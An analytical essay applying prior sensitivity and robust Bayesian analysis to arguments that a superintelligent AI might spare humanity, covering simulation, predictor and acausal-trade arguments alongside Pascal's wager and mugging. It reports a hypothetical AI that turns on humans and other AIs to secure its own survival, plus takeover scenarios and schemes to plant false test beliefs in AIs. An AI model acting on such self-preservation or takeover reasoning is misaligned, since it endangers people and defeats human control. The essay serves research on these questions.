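# Prior sensitivity analysis for speculative arguments about advanced AI behavior

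## Arguments about AI that rest on probabilities nobody can estimate

Prior sensitivity analysis tests how much a conclusion depends on the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the evidence. Statisticians developed it for problems with data, where those starting probabilities can affect the final estimate. It also suits some arguments about advanced AI whose conclusions depend mostly on starting probabilities that nobody has data to settle.

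The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that a superintelligent AI would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight, and argued that the smallness of this loss gives humans no reason to expect mercy. *Alignment by default*, a short forum post, answers that the AI might be in a simulation whose makers want to see whether it spares its creators. If the AI gives that scenario a probability well above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and passing the test is worth roughly as much to it as everything it would otherwise own, then sparing humans is the better bet.

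A commenter objected that the makers of a simulation might just as well be testing the AI's willingness to kill its creators, or its skill at designing a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star). An AI that spared humans could fail those tests. These opposed scenarios reward the act that the argument's favored scenario punishes, or punish the act that it rewards. Given such scenarios, exceeding the threshold of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is no longer enough, and the argument depends on how probable the sparing test is relative to its opposites. The post's author first conceded that there was "no telling in principle which set outweighs the other", but later argued that a test for killing is very implausible. The commenter saw no reason to think so. They disagreed about the ratio of two probabilities, with no observations to support either view.

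### Three families of argument

Simulation arguments hold that an AI cannot rule out that its world is a computation and that whoever runs it will reward or punish what the AI does. The usual claim is that an AI that has overpowered humanity would therefore leave humans alive. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gives a detailed version in which a future human civilization runs the simulations and rewards the AIs that behave well. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes deliberately planting this doubt by publishing text from which a young AI might infer that its benevolence is being tested in a simulation with an unknown number of levels.

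Predictor arguments start from a different worry, that something has already predicted what the AI will choose. In the standard example, a traveler is stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads people well offers a lift to town, but only to someone who will pay on arrival. Once at the cash machine, the traveler would be better off keeping the money, but a traveler disposed to keep it never gets the lift. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Anthony DiGiovanni and Wei Dai dispute what this example shows about binding one's later self. Applied to AI, the claim is that an advanced system would keep bargains, or behave well when it seems to be alone, because a good enough predictor would have treated it differently otherwise. The strength of this argument depends on how probable an accurate predictor is compared with no predictor, or with one that rewards the opposite disposition.

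Acausal arguments hold that two agents with no contact might still cooperate if each can work out how the other reasons. Matolcsi regards his own proposal as basically such a trade. Humans give some planets to an AI's goals in worlds where they keep control, and the AI leaves Earth alone in worlds where it wins. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* examines what a superintelligent AI might do under different decision theories, or rules for evaluating acts. Even an AI indifferent to humans might spare them as a hedge against meeting other powerful agents, or put off an irreversible step such as wiping out its creators. An AI that counts only the causal effects of its acts might spare humans only if it expected them to be causally useful. Here the ratio compares worlds that contain a willing partner with worlds that contain none, or that contain agents who want the reverse.

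### Priors, likelihoods and odds

To illustrate the probability theory, suppose one in five coins in a box has two heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times and gets three heads. Is the coin two-headed?

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the tosses: 1/5 for "two-headed" and 4/5 for "fair". The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Three heads are certain with a two-headed coin and have probability 1/8 with a fair one. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the Bayes factor, here 8, which measures how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over the other. The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects these quantities, and its odds form is the most convenient:

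$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor. For the coin, the posterior odds are 1/4 × 8 = 2, or two to one, so the probability that the coin has two heads is 2/3.

The first term on the right is the prior ratio, which is the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of another before anyone considers the evidence. In the example it is 1/4. Suppose nobody knows what is in the box. The three heads still multiply the ratio by 8, whatever it is. If there is only one two-headed coin for every hundred fair ones, the posterior odds are 0.08, and the probability that the coin is two-headed is about 7 percent instead of 67. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior ratio.

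An AI that wonders whether it is in a simulation cannot find the prior by counting, as one can with a box of coins, and its evidence may not help either. It sees an Earth with oceans, people and a night sky. Competent simulators would show it the same thing, so this evidence is about equally likely whether or not the AI is in a simulation. The Bayes factor is therefore close to 1, and the posterior ratio is about the same as the prior ratio.

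The choice between two acts depends more on the ratios between the scenarios' probabilities than on the separate probabilities, because multiplying every scenario's weight by the same positive number never changes which act has the higher expected value. This leaves the analyst with less to estimate, since an argument with three scenarios contains only two independent ratios. It also means that a scenario has to be probable enough relative to the others, which rules out the common defense that a speculative scenario need only be "not too improbable".

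### Why the ratio resists estimation

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of how many houses have burned, but there are no comparable records of which AIs were in simulations. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes doubted that every pair of probabilities can be compared numerically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. The philosopher Isaac Levi later argued that someone who declines to name a number may be clear about their own beliefs and judge that any number would be arbitrary.

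The difficulty is greater for simulated AIs, because the simulations one would count do not exist yet and their number may depend on rivals. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's proposal, pointed out that an AI that had won could run its own simulations to offset the human ones. Wei Dai doubted that anyone today can bind their descendants to run the human ones. Another commenter suggested that a young AI, not knowing whether those descendants would follow through, would put the chance at 0.5. That figure depends on listing only two options. If "they follow through" is split into rewarding the AI generously and rewarding it poorly, the same reasoning gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

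The probabilities under discussion can differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Nate Soares, who has written against arguments of this type, considered the case in which humanity is 75 even-odds quantum events away from success. The worlds where it succeeds would then have a relative weight of about 3 × 10⁻²³, too little for the survivors to trade for even one star on the losers' behalf. He offered 75 as the threshold at which trade fails, not as a measurement. In the same comments under Matolcsi's post, another commenter thought a 10 percent chance of an aligned AI was reasonable, give or take a factor of ten. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from disagreement about which worlds to include.

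A ratio can also be hard to estimate because the hypotheses predict the same observations. Econometricians often meet this problem, since several causal stories about an economy can fit the same data equally well. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent when every possible data set has the same probability under both. They separate the part of the prior that data can revise from the unrevisable prior, which divides probability among equivalent values. If two mints made the two-headed coins in the box, and their coins were alike in every detectable way, a million tosses could establish that a coin has two heads but would not change the relative probability of the mints. In Matolcsi's proposal the equivalence is deliberate, because the simulators devote substantial resources to making sure that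 a young AI cannot tell their world from the original.

Finally, some ratios depend on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own location. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to two histories. In the first, nobody runs simulations and it is the only AI with its experiences. In the second, one original AI and 999 simulated ones all have those experiences. The self-indication assumption weights each history by the number of observers in the AI's position. All 1,001 possible positions then count equally, and 999 of them are simulated, so the odds of being in a simulation are about 500 to 1. The self-sampling assumption keeps each history's probability at one half and divides the second history's half equally among its 1,000 AIs, so the odds are almost exactly 1 to 1. Both rules have serious defenders, and the AI cannot determine which to use by observation. Soares would accept neither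 calculation, because he expects simulated copies to count for little compared with copies in ordinary physics and thinks the number of simulations makes no difference.

The choice of rule can change how an AI is predicted to behave. *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* describes an AI that treats its place in the sequence of all AI observers as random. Such an AI would be 95 percent confident that the total number of AI observers will be less than 20 times the number so far. If the number keeps growing exponentially, the AI would expect the sequence to end within a few doublings, and if it were intent on its own survival, it might turn on humans and other AIs. The self-indication assumption cancels this inference by giving more weight to histories with more observers.

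These obstacles call for different responses, so it helps to identify which one an argument faces. If nobody has counted the relevant cases, someone may eventually do so. But better instruments cannot distinguish hypotheses that predict the same observations, and no amount or kind of data will settle a dispute over self-location.

### Robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians faced a milder form of the problem decades ago. The mathematician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view usually associated with him is that a person has precise probabilities in a "black box" they cannot open, and can get only rougher judgments from it, such as that one thing is more likely than another. Good also argued in the 1960s that people find it easier to state a set of priors than a single one, and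 Giacomini and colleagues still give this as a reason for working with sets.

Kadane and Srinivasan trace early work on the sensitivity of Bayesian decisions to a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage. The subject grew into a field in the 1980s and early 1990s, largely around James Berger. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) studied how far the posterior probability could move if a stated prior contained a given amount of error. Berger held that an answer is good only if every reasonable model and prior would lead to approximately the same one, and Lavine (1987) started from this position in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*. Interest then declined. *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a 2016 comment, suggests that new simulation methods drew statisticians toward more ambitious models. Econometricians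 still use the approach, mainly because they have no alternative when data cannot revise their priors.

Robust Bayesian analysis tests which conclusions hold across a set of priors, whereas an ordinary analysis uses only one. In *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, Bose varies the prior over the set and calls the result robust if the range of answers is small. A wide range means that reasonable people could reach different answers from the same evidence.

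Trying two or three priors to see whether anything changes is a weaker exercise, partly because people try values near their first guess. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes checks that use whatever alternatives come to mind as ad hoc. An analyst who tests prior ratios of 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 for the coin will find "two-headed" more likely than not every time, and won't learn that 1/100 reverses the answer.

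Intuition about which priors are extreme can also be wrong, so someone looking by hand for the highest possible answer may move the prior in the wrong direction. Lavine gives an example with a trial whose chance of success is unknown. The prior puts probability 0.8 on a chance of 0.1, and probability 0.1 on each of 0.8 and 0.9. After one failure, the probability that the next trial succeeds is about 0.129. Moving all the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the prior more optimistic but lowers this prediction to about 0.122. A failure is less likely if the chance of success is 0.9 than if it is 0.8, so more of the posterior ends up on 0.1.

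Formal methods of sensitivity analysis are either local or global. A local analysis measures how fast the posterior changes when the prior changes very slightly. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models* (2013) describes a global analysis as finding the extreme priors among all those compatible with what the analyst has stated, usually without working through the rest. Global analysis is the right kind for speculative arguments about AI, because a rate of change at one point is of little use when a ratio could be off by a factor of a thousand.

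The analyst first writes the argument as a choice between two acts, with a payoff for each act in every scenario, including opposed scenarios. The payoffs determine the break-even ratio, which is the prior ratio at which the two acts have equal expected value. The analyst then defines Γ, the set of all prior distributions they are unwilling to rule out, and gives reasons for its limits. Next, the analyst computes the range, from the lowest answer over Γ to the highest, and the tipping factor, the smallest factor by which relative prior weights must change to reverse the conclusion. The analyst then checks whether any obtainable evidence could narrow the range, though no evidence will change the unrevisable prior. If the same act has the higher expected value for every prior in Γ, the conclusion is robust and the analysis can stop. If the range includes opposite answers, expected value alone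 cannot determine the choice, and the analyst needs a further rule, such as choosing the act whose worst expected loss over Γ is smallest.

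## Writing the argument as a choice with a break-even ratio

A claim such as "the AI will spare humans in case someone is testing it" combines assumptions about what the AI can do, which worlds it might be in and what it stands to gain or lose. Writing the claim as a decision table separates these assumptions. This takes four steps.

1. List the acts. Two are usually enough: the act that the argument recommends and the best alternative to it.
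2. List the scenarios, which must not overlap, and give each one a column. For every scenario that rewards the recommended act, look for an opposed scenario that punishes it.
3. Fill in the payoff of each act in each scenario, and subtract the alternative's payoff from the recommended act's. If the difference is zero, as with a simulator who rewards the AI whatever it does, the column has no effect on the choice.
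4. Multiply each difference by the probability of its scenario and add the results. The recommended act is better if the total is positive. Setting the total to zero gives the break-even ratio.

The fourth step assumes that the choice does not change the probabilities of the scenarios. Decision theories differ on that assumption in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already guessed the choice.

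The standard example for this procedure is an invented choice with three scenarios. Acting loses 1 in the ordinary world (B), gains 10 if a rewarder is watching (R) and loses 10 if an opponent is watching (O). Refraining always yields 0.

| | Ordinary world (B) | Rewarder watching (R) | Opponent watching (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −1 | +10 | −10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of acting is −P(B) + 10P(R) − 10P(O). Dividing by P(B) leaves two prior ratios, u = P(R)/P(B) and v = P(O)/P(B), and acting is better exactly when

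$$10u - 10v > 1$$

Without the opponent in the table, acting is better whenever u is above 0.1, so a person who puts u at 0.3 should act. With the opponent included, acting is better only when u − v is above 0.1. The same person should then act if v is 0.1, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, but refrain if v is 0.25, since 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. Both u and v are unknown, and a good argument that u is large does not show that the difference between them is above 0.1.

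| v | Break-even u | R must be more probable than O by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100.1 | 1.001 |

The easy test is nearly right when opponents are very improbable. But if watchers of both kinds are common, what the AI gives up by acting hardly matters, and the choice depends on which kind is more common. So an argument that simulations are extremely numerous gives little support by itself to the claim that an AI would behave well in case it is in one, because it raises both u and v.

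The payoffs need as much care as the scenarios. *Alignment by default* assumed that an AI that spared humans would lose only the sunlight they used, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. Commenters pointed out that surviving humans might fight back during a takeover or later build a rival AI. The post's author replied that the AI would lose a negligible amount by forbidding them to build one. But if the remaining risk carried an expected loss of even a millionth of everything the AI stands to own, the break-even ratio would be more than two thousand times higher than if the AI lost only the sunlight.

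### The many-gods objection

Philosophers have argued about the omission of an opposing scenario since the eighteenth century, in debates over Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that anyone unsure whether God exists should bet on God, because a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only something finite if not. Ian Hacking called this "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the wager seems to work however improbable God is.

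Denis Diderot answered Pascal in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Pascal's table has one column for the Catholic God and one for everything else, so the second column includes gods with other rules, some directly opposed to those of Pascal's God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes the Professor's God, who rewards people who stay skeptical for lack of evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. An opposed scenario does not need a god. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers discuss Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober's suggestion that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

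Some critics think that the mere possibility of such a scenario defeats the wager. If a skeptic-favoring god has any positive probability, disbelief also has infinite expected value, and the two options tie. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, rejects this version although he thinks the wager fails. He imagines an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One lottery ticket wins if the draw is black and the other if it is white. With an infinite prize both tickets have infinite expected value, yet nobody would be indifferent between them. The relative probabilities must therefore count, and Duncan makes them count by replacing the infinite reward with a finite number H, as large as one likes. Belief then beats disbelief exactly when

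$$p_c - p_s > \frac{f}{H}$$

Here p_c is the probability of a god who saves only Christians, p_s is the probability of a god who saves only skeptics, and f is a finite sum of worldly gains and losses. As H grows, the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks toward zero, and the choice depends almost entirely on which god is more probable. The standard example has the same form, since its condition can be written as u − v > 1/10.

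### Are opposed scenarios less natural?

Defenders of the wager reply that the rival gods are too contrived to deserve much weight. *Pascal's Challenge* calls a god who punishes his own believers a philosopher's invention and sets him aside. Jeff Jordan discounts gods with no tradition behind them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest god. *Alignment by default* dismissed a test for killing in much the same way.

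Suppose this is right and the opponent is a fraction k as probable as the rewarder, so that v = ku. Acting is then better in the standard example when u exceeds 0.1/(1 − k). If the opponent is half as probable as the rewarder, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If it is nine-tenths as probable, the threshold is 1, so the rewarder must be more probable than the ordinary world. At moderate stakes, then, the opponent being somewhat less natural than the rewarder isn't enough to make acting better.

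When the stakes are enormous, a slight advantage in probability would be enough, but someone has to show that it exists. Duncan tries to do this for the two gods. Scripture gives the Christian-favoring god some support, though he considers it extremely weak. But a god who withholds evidence and then rewards people for respecting its absence seems less unjust than one who withholds it and then demands belief. Duncan puts both probabilities at a small fraction of 1 percent and doubts that anyone can weigh scripture against morality finely enough to detect a difference of 0.001 percent between them. He does not fully assess the New Testament, and a reader who trusts it more than he does will get a different result. But that reader would have to defend a ranking of the two gods, which the original wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

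Judgments of naturalness also tend to compare one scenario with one other, whereas u and v each cover a whole class. The commenter who objected to *Alignment by default* suggested that the simulated AI might be a component of a stronger AI looking for the best way to get rid of humanity, or a video-game character being tested before release. Either story may be less natural than a test of mercy, but there could be many more like them, and v is their sum. Appealing to tradition to choose among religions has the same problem. Paul Saka replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that Pascal's contemporaries knew of Islam, Judaism, and several kinds of paganism and Protestantism. Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, argues that simplicity also fails to select one god, although he thinks the problem has another solution.

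The reply is more promising when it includes a reason why the scenario's authors would prefer one act to the other. The post's author suggested one for simulated AIs, which is that people who simulate humans building an AI presumably care whether it spares them. The commenter answered that an AI inside a simulation does not know who its creators are. The two sides can then at least argue about who would run such simulations.

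### Very large stakes and Pascal's mugging

A finite reward can cause much the same trouble as an infinite one, though infinite rewards also raise technical problems of their own. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger without a gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one.

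In the standard example, without the opponent and with a reward of S in place of 10, acting is better when Su exceeds 1. The break-even ratio is therefore 1/S, and a mugger can lower it as far as he likes by promising more. If Pascal makes a mistake, it is stating his probability before he hears the promise. He was more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he put the chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet at one in a thousand, and the chance of getting 2,000 times as much lower still.

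Whether to act depends on how quickly u falls as S grows. Suppose u is 0.2 for a reward of 10, so acting has an expected gain of 2 against a cost of 1. The table gives the expected gain, Su, for larger rewards under three assumptions about the prior.

| Reward S | Break-even u | Su if u falls like 1/√S | Su if u falls like 1/S | Su if u falls like 1/S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
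| 1,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 632 | 2 | 0.00002 |

If u falls like 1/S, the size of the promise makes no difference, so a person should either accept all the offers or refuse them all. If u falls like 1/S², every offer above 20 is bad, and bigger promises are worse. If u falls more slowly than 1/S, a large enough promise is always worth accepting. Adding an opponent with equal stakes replaces u with u − v, and in the slower case even a tiny difference between u and v determines the choice once S is large enough.

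These comparisons concern one promise of a stated size. An agent who considers every possible reward has to add up each reward multiplied by its probability, and the sum may be infinite. The St. Petersburg game pays 2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. A prize of size S has probability 1/S, so each prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If the probabilities of these doubling prizes fell like 1/S², the expected value would be finite. But if every whole number were a possible prize, it would be infinite even with probabilities that fell like 1/S², because the contributions would shrink only like 1/S.

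Yudkowsky (2007), who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, worried about an AI with a standard formal prior that does not fall fast enough as the promised payoff grows. This prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) works through the numbers. A mugger's claim that he will save 10¹⁰⁰ lives might take more than 332 bits to specify, which is enough to reduce its probability to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If he offers to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the claim would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits for its probability to fall in proportion. But the number takes only a few symbols to write, so the claim is hardly more complex than before. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Bostrom's mugger promises too little to expose the problem. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸ anyway.

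An analyst can always choose a steeper prior, but needs a reason for it. In Hiller and Hasan's (2023) dialogue *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Pascal first adopts a probability that falls roughly like 1/S. The mugger responds by claiming that exponentially many colleagues are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected total infinite again. Pascal switches to a prior that falls exponentially, but then has to admit that his only reason for it is that he wants to keep his wallet.

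Hiller and Hasan prefer to add the missing column, in which some other stranger in the alley rewards Pascal for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. They add that a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger is lying. They acknowledge that the symmetry has limits. For example, stepping away from the mugger lowers the chance that he will knock Pascal out, and no equal and opposite scenario offsets that.

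The symmetry has to be nearly exact. At a reward of 10¹⁸, u and v must agree to within 10⁻¹⁸ for Pascal to be safe whichever is larger. Having no reason to favor either is much weaker than knowing that they agree so closely. Under the original 2007 post, one commenter said that the possibilities should cancel, because the mugger is as likely to kill people if paid as if not. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance, and at these stakes the slightest tendency to do so would be enough to prevent this. Yudkowsky had already warned that an AI's behavior would depend on any tiny differences that remained.

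### Bounded utility and penalties on influence

One way to limit the stakes is to cap utility. If no outcome can be worth more than M, the break-even ratio for a single reward never falls below 1/M. With a cap of a million, Pascal can ignore any rewarder less than a millionth as probable as the ordinary world, however large a reward the mugger promises. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many decision theorists consider unbounded utilities irrational because of problems like the St. Petersburg game, while others keep unbounded utilities and look for new ways to rank the options.

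A ceiling on utility has to describe what the agent actually values. Near the ceiling, the agent barely distinguishes between saving a million lives and saving a billion, and some people will find that worse than losing a wallet. Someone predicting an AI's behavior also cannot simply assume that its utility function is bounded. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and meets a stranger who threatens to eradicate paperclips across the universe. The AI might give in if it thought the threat had even a 10⁻¹² chance of being real, so it might want to change its own utility function to become immune to such threats. A ceiling also does not remove the opponent. With M at a million, acting is better when u − v exceeds a millionth, which is still a very small difference to judge.

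The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the prior instead. Few individuals can ever decide the fate of N others, so the probability of being one of them should be roughly 1/N. This leverage penalty gives a principled reason for the prior to fall like 1/S. The number of lives the mugger mentions then cancels out, and the value of his offer depends on the strength of his evidence. If he does something that a real wizard would be a thousand times more likely to do than a fraud, his offer becomes a thousand times more attractive.

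*Pascal's Muggle* presents the main objection through a story. The mugger tears open the sky, but his victim still refuses to believe him, because human senses cannot take in enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. A few days later the victim rejects a colleague's well-supported theory of dark energy because it would let humanity's descendants create too many people. If the prior falls like 1/S², the victim would also keep the five dollars, since the evidence would have to be about S times more likely if the mugger's claim were true just to offset the extra factor of 1/S. If the prior falls like 1/S, the victim might well pay while remaining practically certain that the offer is false. Yudkowsky finds that state of mind odd but knows of no better prior than one that combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty.

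Less extreme cases don't have this problem. He estimates that, under the leverage penalty, the prior probability that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived would decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ units of life is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence would overcome. It is less clear whether the penalty applies to the AI arguments, because it depends on how many individuals one agent can affect, whereas a simulator might give an enormous reward to a single AI.

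### Finding what carries the conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Pascal's wager into a table of payoffs, a positive probability that God exists, and a rule to maximize expected utility. Any argument in this form has the same three parts, so an analyst can change one at a time and see whether the recommended act changes.

In the standard example, u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, and acting is favored by 2 to 1. Raising v above 0.2 reverses the answer, and so does cutting both stakes from 10 to below 5. Changing either the prior or the payoffs by little more than a factor of two is therefore enough to reverse the answer.

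To vary the decision rule, the analyst can replace expected value maximization with stochastic dominance, under which one option beats another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some level. Based on the table alone, acting does not dominate refraining, because it carries a 79 percent chance of a loss. Tarsney (2018) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that the two rules often agree once an agent is sufficiently uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from the choice. They can still disagree when an option's advantage comes from a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff, since dominance then no longer requires the gamble. A steeper prior, a ceiling on utility or a different decision rule could each reverse Pascal's decision to surrender his wallet.

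*Alignment by default* gives a more lopsided result. Suppose a simulator's reward or punishment is worth as much to the AI as everything it would otherwise own, u is 0.02, and v is 0.01. Sparing humans then has the higher expected value, and still would if the AI's loss were twenty million times the value of the lost sunlight. If the two ratios are swapped, killing humans is better even if the AI loses nothing by sparing them.

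## Deciding which priors to allow

Swapping u and v was enough to reverse the simulation argument's conclusion, so that conclusion depends on which pairs of u and v belong in Γ, the set of allowed priors. There are no frequencies to justify limits on that set, so each limit needs some other justification.

### What a comparison buys

People who cannot put a number on u or v may still be confident that a rewarder is at least twice as likely as an opponent, so that v is at most u/2. In the standard example, acting is better when 10u − 10v exceeds 1. In the worst allowed case, v = u/2, this condition becomes 5u > 1. Acting is therefore better whenever u exceeds 0.2, and the analyst no longer needs a separate upper limit on v.

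A slightly weaker comparison does not help. If a rewarder is only "at least as likely" as an opponent, v may equal u. The gains and losses from watchers then cancel, and acting still loses 1 in the ordinary world, however large u is.

The set should include the comparison between u and v directly, because separate ranges for u and v lose it. Suppose one expert puts u at 0.3 and v at 0.1, and another puts them at 3 and 1.5. Both pairs of values favor acting. But if the analyst records only that u lies between 0.3 and 3 and v between 0.1 and 1.5, the set also contains u = 0.3 with v = 1.5, which neither expert believes and which favors refraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a coin of unknown bias to illustrate the problem. Heads and tails can each have any probability from 0 to 1, but those two ranges don't record that the probabilities add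 up to 1.

A list of comparisons is enough to define a set of priors. The philosopher Mark Kaplan starts from someone who ranks some options and is undecided about others. Each consistent way of completing the ranking corresponds to a probability function, and the set contains all of these functions. A small bonus would settle the choice for someone who is indifferent between two options, but may not for someone who is undecided. For example, if Γ contains priors with u − v = 0.2 and u − v = −0.2, adding 0.01 to the payoff from acting will not make acting better under every prior.

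Comparing R with O does not rule out that both are extremely improbable. Setting a lower bound on u also requires comparing R with the ordinary world, and this second comparison is often harder to defend.

### Reasons for a comparison

A causal story can support a comparison between two scenarios by removing the factors they share. Suppose the same civilizations would run both kinds of simulation. The number of such civilizations and the price of computing then affect u and v equally and cancel out of v/u, so the ratio depends on the civilizations' motives. If at least two thirds of the simulations reward the act and the rest punish it, v is at most u/2.

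Stories are less useful for setting a lower bound on u, because they have several steps and nobody may know how the steps are related. If a civilization capable of simulations has probability 0.6 and a wish to reward merciful AIs has probability 0.7, the probability of both is between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on how they are correlated. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the range is 0 to 0.3, so a story made of fairly plausible steps may not give a lower bound above 0.

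Simplicity can look more exact than it is, because the length of a description depends on the language. Under the formal prior that worried Yudkowsky, v would be exactly u/2 if R and O each had a single version and O took one bit more to describe. But a language with a short word for "opponent" might make O shorter. The philosopher Jon Williamson, who defends precise priors, faces a similar problem and replies that the choice of language encodes some of our evidence. That is plausible for a language that people developed while studying the subject, but less so for simulators, because nobody has had any dealings with them.

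When experts disagree, the set of priors can contain one for each expert. Averaging their opinions instead can introduce a belief that none of them holds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person gives two events a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both consider the events independent. Averaging gives each event a probability of 1/2 and a probability of 5/18 that both occur. Independence would require 1/4, so the events are no longer independent under the average.

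The range of a panel's answers also depends on who was on the panel and which worlds they had in mind, as it did in the debate over Matolcsi's proposal. An analyst who takes the lowest and highest answers without asking what each person was estimating gets a very wide range that doesn't represent any panelist's uncertainty.

### Symmetry and the principle of indifference

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. In the standard example, it gives each of the three scenarios a probability of 1/3, so u and v are both 1, and refraining is better. Dividing the rewarders into human descendants and aliens produces four scenarios with a probability of 1/4 each, so u is 2, v is 1, and acting is better. Dividing the opponents instead makes refraining better again.

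Measured quantities raise the same difficulty. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) discusses Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 meters. Indifference between sides of 0 to 1 meter and sides of 1 to 2 meters gives a probability of 1/2 that the next box has sides no longer than 1 meter. But the faces have areas of up to 4 square meters, and indifference among four equal ranges of area gives a probability of 1/4 that its faces are no larger than 1 square meter. These two probabilities conflict because a box has sides no longer than 1 meter exactly when its faces are no larger than 1 square meter.

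One reply is to apply the principle of indifference to whichever quantity appears basic in the evidence. Someone told that a factory makes boxes of random side length should then spread probability evenly over lengths. Bradley finds this reply strange. It helps even less with simulators, because an analyst could just as well count simulations, civilizations or motives.

Bradley distinguishes known symmetries from cases where we only lack a reason to think a symmetry fails. A known symmetry should hold in every prior in the set. In the other cases, it is enough that the set as a whole stays the same when the labels are swapped.

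In the standard example, the two requirements have different consequences. If the analyst knows that a simulator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to reward or punish the act, u equals v in every prior and refraining is robust. If the analyst cannot say whether reward or punishment is more likely, the set must contain a mirror image of each prior. A prior with u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, for example, requires one with u = 0.1 and v = 0.3. Acting can never be robust over such a set, because every prior that favors it has a mirror image that favors refraining. Refraining is robust only if no prior in the set has u − v above 0.1, and the symmetry alone does not guarantee that.

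### Averaging over the unknown ratio

An analyst could avoid choosing a set by treating the ratio as another unknown quantity and averaging over it. Suppose there are no opponents, so v = 0, and acting is better when P(R) exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. The analyst doesn't know the order of magnitude of u and makes it log-uniform, so every factor of ten between a lower limit a and an upper limit b is equally probable. One advantage of this choice is that, with limits such as 1/1,000 and 1,000, it gives the same result whether the analyst starts from the ratio of R to B or from the ratio of B to R.

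Since P(R) = u/(1 + u), its average is

$$\frac{\ln(1+b)-\ln(1+a)}{\ln b-\ln a}$$

If u ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10², the average is about 0.25, and acting is better by a wide margin. If the lower limit falls to 10⁻³⁰, the average is about 0.06, and refraining is better. The average is roughly the share of the range's orders of magnitude that lie above u = 1, which is two out of eight in the first case and two out of thirty-two in the second.

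| Lower limit of u | Upper limit of u | Average P(R) | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10² | 0.25 | Act |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10² | 0.06 | Refrain |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁴ | 0.12 | Act |

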